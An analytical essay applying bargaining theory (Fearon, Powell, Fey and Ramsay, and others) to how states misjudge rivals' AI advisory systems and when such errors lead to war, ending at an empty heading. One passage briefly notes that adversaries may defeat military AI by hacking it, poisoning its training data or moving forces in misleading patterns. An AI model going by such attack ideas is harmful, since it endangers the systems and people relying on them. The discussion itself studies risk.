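# Misjudging a rival state's AI advisors: causes, direction of error and risk of conflict

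## What it means to misjudge a rival's AI advisors

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to analyse rival states, forecast their moves and advise leaders on how to respond. Suppose two such governments, A and B, are in a dispute over a strait. A's system processes satellite images, intercepted messages and B's public statements, and gives A's national security staff an estimate each morning of whether B will send warships. B has a similar system. Each government knows from procurement notices, speeches or spies that the other has such a system, but neither knows how good the other's is. A can count B's ships in satellite images, but it has no comparable way to measure how often B's forecasts are right or how often B's cabinet members read them.

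Advisory AI is any AI system that gives a state's leaders or staffs analysis, forecasts or recommended courses of action but leaves the decisions to people. Software that steers a drone is not advisory AI. Advisory quality is how much advisory AI improves a state's decisions. It depends on the model, the data, how well the system fits into staff work, and whether leaders heed the advice.

Each of these can fail while the others are in order. B's model might write fluent summaries but be unable to tell a naval exercise from preparations for an attack. Its forecasts would then be poor even with fresh data and attentive leaders. Or the model might be excellent, but B's staff feed it week-old images, so it places a fleet in a harbour the fleet has already left. Even with a good model and good data, B may run the system on a network that the crisis team cannot access, so the warning reaches the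 minister after the meeting. Or a correct warning may arrive on time, but the minister ignores it because he has dealt with A for twenty years and trusts his own judgment more.

Advisory quality can also be negative, since a government that relies on a bad system may make worse decisions than it would with no system. So A could not learn how good B's advisors are just by testing B's model, even if A had a copy.

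### Errors about capabilities and errors about intentions

Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, used the word misperception broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react to a policy. Here it means only a gap between what a state believes about a rival's capabilities or intentions and what is true. Jack Levy, in *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983), separated errors about capabilities from errors about intentions on the ground that they lead to war by different routes. Few people expected the German blitzkrieg to bring France down, as Jervis notes, which was an error about capabilities. Hitler's doubt in the summer of 1939 that Britain would fight was an error about intentions.

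A false belief about the quality of B's advisory AI (a misperception of the advisor, for short) is an error about a capability. Because this capability affects how well B foresees and chooses, the error can also distort A's reading of B's intentions. Jervis distinguishes misreading a state's motives from misreading the situation that the state faces, and he observes that leaders who meet an unwelcome surprise usually conclude that they had the motives wrong. He was writing about statesmen rather than AI systems, but his point seems to carry over. Suppose B's warships stray into A's waters because B's system misjudged where A would tolerate them. If A rates B's advisors highly, it will find a blunder hard to believe, and the move will look deliberate. If A thinks B's advisors are poor, it can put the incident down to incompetence, and it may do the same when B is really probing.

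In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy treats military capability as relative. States weigh a rival's forces only against their own, so he has no separate category for errors about one's own strength. AI advisors can be treated the same way. State A may wrongly think that it can outwit state B because it underrates B's system or because it overrates its own, and either mistake shifts A's behavior in a crisis in the same direction. A government that overrates both its own AI and its rival's could still compare the two about correctly. Evidence that people overrate AI in general therefore does not show whether a state would feel stronger or weaker than its rival.

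Proving that A had misjudged B's advisors would be hard. Jervis argues that even with ordinary weapons, only war reveals the true military balance. War might not reveal the quality of advisors, because good advice is only one of many causes of victory. Jervis also points out that a single failure does not prove a probabilistic judgment wrong. If B's system gives a 90 per cent chance that A will back down, and A fights, the forecast may still have been sound. Grading the system takes many cases, and grave crises are rare. B may therefore not know how good its own advisors are, in which case even its most candid officials could not tell A.

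Researchers must also choose whether to judge a belief by whether it turned out to be true or by whether it was reasonable given the information available at the time. Jervis's example is Robert Vansittart, a senior British Foreign Office official who concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could and overturn the status quo. Vansittart was right, but it is not clear that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the military officials who disagreed with him. A might likewise be right about B's advisors by luck, and counting correct guesses would not reveal this.

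Finally, showing that states misjudge one another's advisors does not show that the misjudgment is dangerous. Many errors have no effect, and states can go to war knowing the risks. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty. Its leaders thought that Japan's military position was deteriorating and that it stood to gain influence over its neighbours.

### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

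The Japanese case was about timing, as is much of the worry about AI. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state believes it holds an advantage that will fade, and a window of vulnerability is one in which it believes a rival's advantage leaves it exposed. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera's lecture notes for his MIT course, links both to preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. If war is likely anyway, the declining state prefers to fight early. The pressure to strike first in a crisis is different because it affects both sides, since each gains by moving before the other. Windows mainly give the declining side a reason to attack, though Van Evera allows that rising states can also turn aggressive when they come to think their new power entitles them to higher status.

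Advisory AI could lead A to see either sort of window. A may believe that its own forecasts are better than B's for now, but that B will catch up within a year. Or A may believe that B's system will soon anticipate its every move, so it had better act quickly. Both beliefs are partly about the future, and Levy does not count a false expectation about the future as a misperception, although he grants that such expectations can be important in their own right. A could be right about the quality of B's advisors today and wrong about next year's, and its belief about next year's is the one that would give it a motive to hurry.

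Van Evera concludes that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality." The best-known false window dates from the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was deploying new intercontinental missiles and many Americans feared for the survival of their own. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) finds that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet missile force could do and that the window never existed. It also attributes the American military buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the rise in tension that went with it, largely to the sense of vulnerability. The United States did not attack, however. In the subtitle of *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow raised the separate question of whether states act on the windows they think they see.

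### What advisors might correct, and what they might not

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes a hopeful case in which AI makes rivals easier to read. Better intelligence collection and analysis would give a state less opportunity to prepare an attack in secret, making its threats to use force less plausible. Allies who could see more would need less reassurance. A nuclear power could then make do with a smaller arsenal, which would calm its adversaries. But the conditions for this are demanding. All parties need benign intentions and equivalent access to such capabilities, and officials' confidence in the systems has to be justified. If one side falls behind, Geist and Lohn expect it to feel unacceptably vulnerable and grow more suspicious.

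The claim under examination starts from that last possibility. AI advisors may reduce a state's errors about its rival's forces and aims, yet leave or create errors about the rival's advisors. Some errors may remain because a system that helps A count launchers and interpret speeches still has very little information about another system inside B's defence ministry. New errors may arise because B's adoption of that system makes A's knowledge of B out of date. A may have watched B's general staff for decades and formed a fair idea of how they reasoned. Once the staff start to rely on an AI advisor, A has to guess how far that idea still holds.

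If the claim is right, the next questions are whether states would overrate or underrate a rival's advisory AI, and what would follow from the error. The direction of the error does not by itself determine the consequence. Overrating B's AI might frighten A into acting before B gains more, but it might also make A wary of provoking an opponent it believes can foresee everything. Underrating it might tempt A to exploit a rival it thinks is badly advised, or it might simply leave A relaxed. Bargaining theory is needed to work out which errors can lead to war at all. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest is one small randomized crisis game, which compared a rival's AI that players knew about with one that they did not.

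### Two errors about two kinds of system

Geist and Lohn's paper also contains an early argument that adversaries' beliefs about what an AI system can do matter to nuclear strategy at least as much as its real abilities. The paper came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear-security specialists, AI researchers and government officials.

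Geist and Lohn's main example is a system for finding mobile missile launchers. Several nuclear powers put missiles on trucks or trains so that some would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate (second-strike capability). Finding the launchers would not be enough to destroy them, because a launcher can drive away while the warhead is in flight. In RAND's modelling, covering one launcher took three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, or five of 100 kilotons. With cruise missiles fired from close by, one or two warheads were enough. So a state with a good tracking system might still be far from able to carry out a disarming strike. But the state that owns the launchers cannot be sure of this, and if it fears for its deterrent, it may strike first or build more missiles. Geist and Lohn suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that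 already does.

They think the greater danger with a decision aid is that its user will trust it too much, whereas with the targeting system it is that a rival will overestimate it. They expected that once an AI system could play military wargames at a superhuman level, commanders would give its suggestions at least as much weight as those of human advisers. That trust might be unjustified. No nuclear exchange has ever taken place, so there are no real data to train the system on. Wargames and simulations help, but an opponent will also try to make the system fail by hacking it, corrupting its training data, or moving forces in a pattern that misleads it.

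Geist and Lohn briefly discuss a rival's error about an advisor, which neither half of this contrast covers. They imagine an attacker convinced that it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the other side's system will classify as safe while the missiles are in flight. If the attacker is wrong, it has underrated the advisor, and the mistake encourages it to strike first. They also mention in their conclusions the fear that adversaries may overestimate an AI's capabilities and make catastrophic mistakes, but they do not tie this to advisors in particular.

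The targeting argument does not carry over easily to advisors. If A believes that B can find A's launchers, A knows what it could lose, but if A believes that B gets excellent advice, it can conclude only that B will choose well for B's own goals, which sometimes means leaving A alone. The workshops also recorded the opinions of several dozen specialists and did not measure what states believe. The specialists disagreed about whether computers should influence nuclear decisions at all, and they gave their opinions years before language models could draft a staff assessment.

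The participants did agree that the riskiest period would come immediately after AI enables a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes early "hype periods" in which people overestimate a technology's effectiveness. As the technology improves, "trust gaps" can open in which they underestimate it. The article is about a technology's users, and a rival's beliefs may not change when theirs do. A state whose own officers have given up on a disappointing system may well assume that its rival's system disappoints too, even though the rival has quietly fixed the problem.

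## Bargaining theory: which errors lead to war

Two governments that misjudge each other can still negotiate, and most such errors lead to a poor deal or have no effect. A theory of the dangerous errors has to explain why negotiation would fail. The canonical theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Whatever the outcome of a war over the strait, A and B could have agreed to it beforehand without losing ships and sailors. Fearon asked what prevents states from reaching such agreements.

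Suppose states A and B dispute a stake worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, B wins it with probability 1 − *p*, and the war costs each side a fraction *c* of the stake's value. (Fearon lets the two costs differ, which doesn't affect the argument here.) Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to A on average, and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. Both are better off with any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c*, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. In his example, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

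Strength alone therefore does not explain a war. If A is very likely to win, the bargaining range moves in A's favour and B has to concede more, but the range still exists. Similarly, if B acquired excellent AI advisors and everyone knew exactly how good they were, B would get better terms, but we have no reason so far to expect a war.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the states disagree about it. Neither leader can be risk-seeking. And the stake must be divisible, which Fearon thought it nearly always is, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or take turns. Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even an indivisible stake leaves room for a deal. The two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds as the war would have given them, and avoid the destruction of war. The obstacle is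 that the loser would have no reason to honour the result. So rational states fail to settle mainly because they know things that they cannot credibly tell each other, or because they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain later.

### Secrets and the reasons for keeping them

If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting and no split can satisfy them both. Fearon did not think ignorance was enough to explain this, because rational states could share everything they knew, arrive at the same estimate and find a deal. They do not share it because each also wants good terms. A weak state bluffs because it gains by looking strong, and a state may hide a real advantage that depends on surprise.

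States then give little weight to a rival's honest statements. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Fearon's main case of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War, which closely resembles the problem of advisors. Russia's leaders made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because they were nearly certain they would win a war. Japan's army gave itself even chances. Its estimate was better informed, partly because Japan's far superior intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Japan could not correct the Russians by telling them this, because they would not have believed it, and explaining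 how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The quality of Japan's analysis was therefore one of the hidden facts that affected the odds. Another was how well the reformed Japanese army could fight, which the Russians also knew little about. The case does not show how much each contributed.

### A rival whose advisors may be superior

Fearon's model can treat the quality of a state's AI advisors as private information that shifts the odds of winning. In an example with invented numbers, states A and B dispute a stake worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. B wins a war with probability 0.4 if its AI advisors are ordinary and 0.6 if they are superior, because its commanders then anticipate more of A's moves. Only B knows which kind it has. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

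An ordinary B expects 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from a war, so it will accept an offer of 0.35. A superior B expects 0.55 and will accept nothing less. That gives A two sensible choices:

- It can offer 0.55. B accepts whatever its advisors are like, and A keeps 0.45.
- It can offer 0.35. If B is ordinary, A keeps 0.65. If B is superior, there is a war, which is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to A.

Let *s* be the probability that A assigns to superior advisors. The low offer is worth 0.65(1 − *s*) + 0.35*s*, or 0.65 − 0.3*s*. This is more than 0.45 whenever *s* is below two thirds.

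Suppose that B's advisors are superior, but A has heard mostly about B's failed software projects and puts the chance that they are superior at only 0.3. A expects the low offer to be worth 0.56, so it makes that offer, B refuses, and they fight. If A had put the chance at 0.8, it would have offered 0.55 and B would have accepted. The opposite error does not lead to war. If B's advisors are ordinary but A puts the chance of superior ones at 0.8, A offers 0.55 and B, which would have settled for 0.35, accepts. A has given away a fifth of the stake unnecessarily.

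A gambles on the low offer even when it thinks superior advisors slightly more likely than not, because the error that starts a war hurts A less than the opposite error. Making the low offer to a superior B leaves A 0.1 worse off than the high offer would have, while making the high offer to an ordinary B leaves A 0.2 worse off than the low offer would have. Powell describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. A state that offers more is safer but keeps less, and its best offer usually carries some risk of war.

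The two-thirds threshold depends on the numbers chosen. In general, A gambles when *s* is below *d*/(*d* + 2*c*), where *d* is how much superior advisors add to B's chance of winning and 2*c* is the two sides' combined losses from fighting. If superior advisors added only two percentage points instead of twenty, the threshold would fall to one sixth, because A would have little to gain from a low offer. If each side's losses from fighting were 0.2, the threshold would be one third. Underrating a rival's advisors is therefore most dangerous when good advice greatly improves the chance of winning and the losses from fighting are fairly small. Between nuclear powers, the potential losses should make A much more careful, provided that its leaders think the war could become nuclear.

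In this example, A can reason well and still end up at war. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 that B is superior, A makes the low offer, and war follows whenever B is in fact superior. Underrating B changes the outcome only when it moves A's estimate across the threshold. If A should believe 0.5 but believes 0.3, it makes the same low offer.

The result also does not depend on A making the offers. Suppose A is certain that B's advisors are ordinary when they are superior. Each side then expects to win with probability 0.6, a case of mutual optimism. Each wants at least 0.55 of a stake of 1, so no proposal from either side can satisfy both. If A instead takes an ordinary B to be superior, each expects to win with probability 0.4 and will settle for 0.35, which leaves more room for agreement.

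B's beliefs about itself matter just as much. If B's advisors are ordinary but its ministers think them superior, the ministers will hold out for 0.55. A, having judged B correctly, will offer only 0.35, and war will follow. A can also overrate its own AI. It may know that B's advisors are superior but believe that its own new system cancels the advantage. A then puts B's chance of winning back at 0.4 and returns to the low offer.

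If B is superior, it would like to tell A so, but an ordinary B would make the same claim to get better terms. Fearon shows that in this kind of game, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless A picks its demands at random. Only a costly signal, such as mobilising troops, can change this, and such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

Fearon doubted that secrets about capability often cause wars in practice. If they did, diplomatic records would show leaders who met a firm opponent concluding that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders very often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that disagreements about relative strength might come more from the difficulty of predicting how a war would go than from secrets, since two military staffs with the same facts can reach different conclusions.

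This seems especially likely with AI. Analysts in A and B could look at the same test scores for B's model and disagree about how useful it would be in a naval crisis. Such a disagreement also means that A may learn little when B rejects the low offer. If Fearon's reading of the records is right, A would decide that B was stubborn and would not change its opinion of B's advisors.

### A rival whose advisors may improve

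States can also fail to settle when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose A and B agree about their present strength and that B is about to become stronger. B does not want A to attack while B is still weak, so it would promise to remain moderate. But B will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, and both states know this. In Fearon's account of preventive war, A fears having to accept a worse peace later more than it fears that B will one day attack.

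Powell gave a general condition under which a shift in power leads to war. Each state can use force to lock in an expected share of everything there is to divide, now and later. The surplus they save by not fighting is the total to be divided minus the sum of what both could lock in today. If the amount the rising state can lock in grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next, no offer it can credibly make will satisfy the declining state.

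A second constructed example uses Powell's reasoning. The strait yields 1 in each of ten periods. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner gets the strait's full yield from then on. A's chance of winning today is 0.6, so fighting now is worth 10 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 5.9 to A.

If A waits, B's advisors improve, and from the second period A's chance of winning is *p'*. In the first period, B can give A at most the entire yield, which is 1. Over the nine periods that remain, B will not accept less than it could get by fighting, which is 9(1 − *p'*) − 0.1, so at most 9*p'* + 0.1 is left for A. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 + 9*p'* to A, and A attacks if this is less than 5.9. This happens if A expects *p'* to be below about 0.53, a loss of about seven percentage points.

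Suppose *p'* is 0.5. Both sides would still prefer a deal, because war now gives A 5.9 and B 3.9 out of a total of 10, and a division of 6 to A and 4 to B is better for each. But if B hands over the whole first period, it must accept 4 from the remaining nine, when it could get 9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4 by fighting. A can work this out too, so it does not believe B's promise to accept 4. In Powell's condition, the surplus is 0.2 and the amount that B can lock in has grown by 0.5.

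The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's odds fell by two percentage points a period, they would end at 0.42, well below 0.5. But B could make concessions that kept pace with the decline, so A would never do better by attacking. The sudden drop to 0.5 makes war rational. In this model, believing that AI will improve a rival's decisions slowly is therefore much less dangerous than believing it will improve them suddenly.

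A's calculation depends only on how it expects B's advisors to change, whether or not it is right. If B's system is not going to improve, *p'* stays at 0.6 and waiting could be worth as much as 6.5. But if A expects *p'* to fall to 0.5, it will fight for 5.9 instead. B would like to reassure A that no leap is coming, but it would say the same if one were. B's private information therefore makes the commitment problem worse, and Fearon noted in 1995 that this combination still needed study. His historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. He doubted that this fear caused the war by itself, but thought it had made them much more willing to risk one.

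In the example, A's motive to attack now comes from expecting B's advisors to be better later than A thinks they are today. Overrating them equally in both periods doesn't create this motive. Suppose A does so and wrongly puts its own chance of winning at 0.5 both now and later. Fighting now seems worth 4.9 and waiting up to 5.6, so A waits. But A can wrongly expect the advisors to improve if it underrates them today, as well as if it overrates their future ability. If A's true chance of winning is 0.5 in both periods, but A believes it is 0.6 now and 0.5 later, A attacks to avoid a decline that would not happen.

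### The errors compared

| A's error | What A does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Underrates B's present advisors | Makes the low offer | War if B's advisors are superior |
| Overrates B's present advisors | Makes the high offer | Peace, but A concedes 0.2 more than it needs to |
| Overrates the future growth of B's advisors | Attacks now to avoid a decline | War over a decline that may be imaginary |
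| Underrates the future growth of B's advisors | Waits | Peace, with worse terms for A later |
| Overrates its own present advisors | Makes the low offer, as if it had underrated B's | War if B's advisors are superior |

A government can hold both of the dangerous beliefs about B at once. An official can believe, without contradiction, that B's current AI system is poor and that in two years it will see everything, and each belief pushes A towards war.

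In the fourth row, peace depends on A being wrong. If B's advisors really will cut A's odds to 0.5, A attacks if it forecasts the drop accurately, but not if it fails to see it coming. Powell makes a related point about Britain before the Second World War. For years the British were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. War came as better information made them confident that they were unwilling to satisfy him, which removed a reason to keep negotiating.

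Overrating B's present advisors is also less safe than the table suggests if A thinks they would help B most in a surprise attack. Fearon shows that when a state's odds are much better if it strikes first than if it is attacked first, there may be no settlement that both sides would keep. If war costs each side 0.05, a difference of more than ten percentage points is enough. An A that exaggerates how well B's system could plan such an attack may conclude that B will be tempted whatever the terms, and decide to attack first. The fear of a launcher-tracking system, which Geist and Lohn described, works in a similar way. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement, and did not find leaders thinking in those terms even in 1914. He expected these advantages to narrow the range of possible settlements and so make other bargaining problems harder to solve.

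### Acting on uncertain signs

In the ten-period example, B's advisors improve by themselves, the way an economy might grow. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. Advisory AI seems to be such an investment, since a government has to buy it and build it into staff work.

A can then threaten to attack if B invests. The investment takes time to pay off, so if A can see it being made, A can strike before it does. B knows this and does not invest, so peace prevails. If A cannot see the investment, B may be tempted to invest in secret and present A with the finished result. A knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that B is arming. Debs and Monteiro used the theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and set out the argument for general readers in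 *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013).

In the ten-period example, A might attack on little evidence. Suppose A thinks there is some chance that B is secretly building a system that will cut A's odds to 0.4, and that otherwise they will stay at 0.6. Once this chance exceeds one third, A's expected later odds fall below 0.53 and A will attack, even if it believes that B is probably not building the system. If the evidence justifies an estimate of, say, 35 per cent, A has misperceived nothing, but about two in three such attacks will still fall on a rival with no secret system. Misperception causes further attacks when it raises A's estimate past one third, for example to 40 per cent when it should have been 20.

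Advisory AI is a partly visible investment. State A can often see that state B has signed a contract for a system, but not how much stronger the system will make B. A threat to attack over any such contract would cover many harmless purchases, while a threat limited to effective systems would be hard to apply because A can't easily tell which systems those are.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* challenges the models that treat power shifts as a cause of war, because they assume that states know what shift is coming. If states have to estimate it from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than those models predict. The constructed example illustrates one way doubt might restrain A. A attacks if it is certain that its odds will fall to 0.4, but if it gives the fall a one-in-five chance, it expects later odds of 0.56 and can be persuaded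 to wait. It is hard to say how reassuring this is in the case of AI advisors, because A would have to estimate their future quality from their present quality, which it can barely observe, and from a record of progress that may be a poor guide to the next system.

### What the models leave out

Fearon and Powell wrote about war and territory in general, and applying their results to AI advisors is an inference. Newer formal work on AI rivalry is mostly about other subjects. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose whether to speed up work on AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. They assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks in the same way, so neither can misjudge the other.

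A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), treats the race between the United States and China as a series of games. It finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, does apply both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI, and puts more weight on commitment. But it concerns the period before one state builds a superintelligence, which would shift power far more than better briefings for a general staff would, and its result depends on the size of that shift.

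The examples above also reduce advisory quality to a single number, the chance of winning a war. Good advisors might do more, such as helping B see how high A would go or warning B's ministers that a refusal will bring on a war they do not want. With such advisors, B could negotiate better as well as fight better, and might answer A's low offer with a counter-offer instead of an attack. Advisors who made war less damaging to B without making victory more likely would raise the minimum offer B would accept, as better odds do, and A could underrate that effect too.

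A can also respond without fighting or conceding, by building up its own forces, courting allies or restricting B's trade. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising state is hostile and can adopt limited containment short of war. Containment makes it less worthwhile for a hostile rising state to feign cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to keep the declining state from attacking even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war remains rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. On this account, if A feared B's next system but thought B's aims were modest, it would compete with B without attacking.

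Fearon also deliberately treated each state as one rational actor. Real leaders can start a war and leave soldiers and citizens to bear the losses, and they may ignore their own staff's correct calculations. Fearon set such causes aside to find out what could produce a war without them, and did not claim that they matter less.

Finally, the theory identifies conditions under which war can happen but does not predict when it will. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article that builds on Fearon's, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out when they hold is partly a matter of chance. On this view, explaining why one dispute ended in war and a similar one did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, A could underrate B's advisors in several disputes and fight over only one of them, and a historian would find it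 hard to show that the error caused that war.

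## Whether good advisors would correct the error, and whether states would disclose them

The bargaining examples treat A's belief about B's advisors as fixed, but A could use its own AI advisors to improve it. If AI advisors are good enough to worry about, they should also be able to assess B's AI. A might not need inside information about B's system, because it could reason about why B behaves as it does. If this objection holds, states would misjudge each other less as their advisors improved, and misjudgment would be worst while the advisors were still mediocre.

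### When both sides expect to win

The objection is easiest to test on mutual optimism. In the earlier case, war costs each side 0.05, and A and B each expect to win with probability 0.6, so both demand at least 0.55 of the stake. In general, a deal is impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war, which is 1.1 here. If each side put its chance at 0.54, the estimates would still contradict each other, but each would settle for 0.49 and they could agree. A deal can be impossible even when one side thinks it will probably lose, for example if B puts its chance at only 0.3 and A puts its own at 0.85.

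The two governments' true chances of winning add up to 1, so if each expects a 0.6 chance, at least one is wrong. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay argued that rational governments would realize this before they fought. They illustrate the argument with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. Each then says whether to play. If both agree, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

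Suppose Alice rolls a 4, which beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two. If Bob played every roll, she would gain a sixth on average, which is more than the fee. But Bob can work out the odds too, and he would not play with a 3 or less. So if he agrees, he has at least a 4, and the best Alice can hope for is a tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should he. Anyone who still agrees must have a 5 or a 6, so a 5 is also a bad number to play with. Only sixes remain, and two players with sixes would tie and lose the fee, so neither player ever agrees to play.

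Fey and Ramsay then replace the dice with private reports on matters such as the quality of each country's troops. They treat whatever leaders hear from their advisors as the same kind of private information. They prove that war cannot occur in equilibrium (when each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's) if three conditions hold. First, both sides must have held the same beliefs before either received any private information (a common prior). Second, war must be a public event, so that both sides know when they are about to fight. Third, either side must be able to choose a settlement instead, so that war happens only if both choose to fight.

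The result still holds if leaders reason poorly in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome reports or failing to conclude anything from a report that never arrived. It can fail if the two sides started with different beliefs that differences in their information don't explain.

### One more call before the war

In 2011 Slantchev and Tarar replied, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, that this result comes from the model's assumption that either side can prevent a war by choosing to settle, even when the other would rather fight. They doubt that any state has this power, because a government that dislikes the terms on offer can attack while its rival is still asking for talks.

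Fey and Ramsay argued that if two countries know they are about to fight and can still talk over a hotline, at least one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. Slantchev and Tarar built a game with such a hotline between two countries, A and B, in which only A is content with the status quo. Whenever B refuses an offer, A can make another, and war begins only if A lets the refusal stand. A therefore never has to concede anything. It can repeat its old terms forever, and B, which would be better off at war, has no way to start one. A also learns nothing from B's refusals, since they carry no risk. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that a sensible model of a crisis needs some point at which refusing an offer leads to war.

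Slantchev and Tarar defend the model in which A gambles on a low offer, and treat the gamble as one way mutual optimism causes war. Fey and Ramsay had rejected this reading. They argued that once B turns down the low offer, A can infer that B is strong, and A would then prefer to offer more, so only B is optimistic just before the fighting starts. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this is true only when there are just two kinds of B.

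Their counterexample has three possibilities, and its numbers can be applied to advisors. War costs each side 0.1. B's chance of winning is 0.25 if its advisors are poor, 0.5 if they are decent and 0.75 if they are excellent. Suppose A thinks all three equally likely. Its best opening offer is 0.15, which B accepts only if its advisors are poor. A refusal rules out poor advisors and leaves the other two equally likely. Given another chance, A would offer 0.4, which gives it 0.375 on average. B would need 0.65 if its advisors were excellent, but offering that would leave A with only 0.35. So A can learn from the first refusal, reason correctly, and still offer too little. A would offer enough on a third try if the crisis lasted that long.

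Fey and Ramsay continued the argument but moved to models in which either side can start a war. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they argued that in these models mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they pointed out that only one side in Slantchev and Tarar's model is uncertain about the other's strength, and gave examples in which both sides are uncertain.

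One example concerns an unproven technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. A country may be able to attack with it, only defend against it, or do neither. When the losses from fighting are small, a country that can attack with the technology does so. It usually beats a country with neither ability, which expected to lose, so the war happens without mutual optimism. Two countries that can only defend both rate their chances in a war above even, yet they stay at peace. Their advantage is over a country that can attack, which would have started the war anyway. Each realises that if its own decision matters, it has no advantage.

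In the other, more worrying example, some countries have a weakness that others can exploit, but no country knows whether its rival has it. Given only its own information, every country would do better from the settlement than from a war, so peace is one equilibrium. But suppose each government expects any rival without the weakness to attack. Its own choice then matters only if the rival has the weakness, since any other rival will attack anyway. Attacking a rival with the weakness is better than settling, so every country without the weakness attacks, and the expectation comes true. A flawed AI advisor could be such a weakness. Two governments with excellent advisors could then reason correctly and end up either at peace or at war, depending on what each expected of the other.

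### What two well-advised states could work out

Fey and Ramsay's original argument suggests how good advisors could help correct the error. If B stands firm over the strait, A's system should infer what B's staff must have told B to make it so confident, and lower its estimate of A's chances accordingly. This helps as long as the governments can keep talking. If B can break off talks and attack, as Slantchev and Tarar would insist it can, A may draw the right conclusion too late.

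The inference also needs a starting belief. Alice has not seen Bob's roll, but she knows that his die has six equally likely faces. A has no comparable knowledge of B's advisory AI, because there is no long record of such systems in government from which to judge how often they turn out superior. The two states' systems might start from different beliefs, and then the 2007 theorem would not apply. But they might start from similar ones if they learned from much the same public text. The theorem requires only that the two sides share their starting beliefs, so a shared mistake would do no harm. It is unclear how much the systems would still have in common once each ministry had adapted its own to its doctrine.

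Another difficulty is that B's refusal shows what B believes about its advisors, and B may be wrong. In the two-type example, superior advisors raise B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B has superior advisors and offers 0.35, which B refuses. If only a B with superior advisors would refuse, A now knows that B has them and will raise its offer to 0.55.

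But suppose that six in ten states with ordinary advisors think theirs are superior and also hold out for 0.55. The refusal then raises A's estimate of the probability that B is superior only to about 0.42. Conceding 0.55 would leave A with 0.45, and fighting is now worth about 0.47, so A fights. In this example, A prefers war whenever its estimate after the refusal is below one half. A has made no error, and a better advisor with the same information would give it the same advice. The war results from B's habit of overrating itself, or at least from A's knowledge that states like B often overrate themselves.

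A better system might still extract more from the information A has. Fearon returned to the limits of machine prediction in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, no AI can predict the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the information. Fearon also doubts that any AI could forecast whether a particular war would turn nuclear, because too many unseen interactions affect the outcome.

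A good system could infer more about the quality of B's advisors than about a coin toss, because it could use B's budgets, recruitment and past decisions. But it could not recover a test result that never left B's ministry, so its estimate might be a wide range. That would be better than false confidence, but in the two-type example, A still makes the low offer if it puts the chance of superior advisors at 0.5.

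### Would faster progress clear things up?

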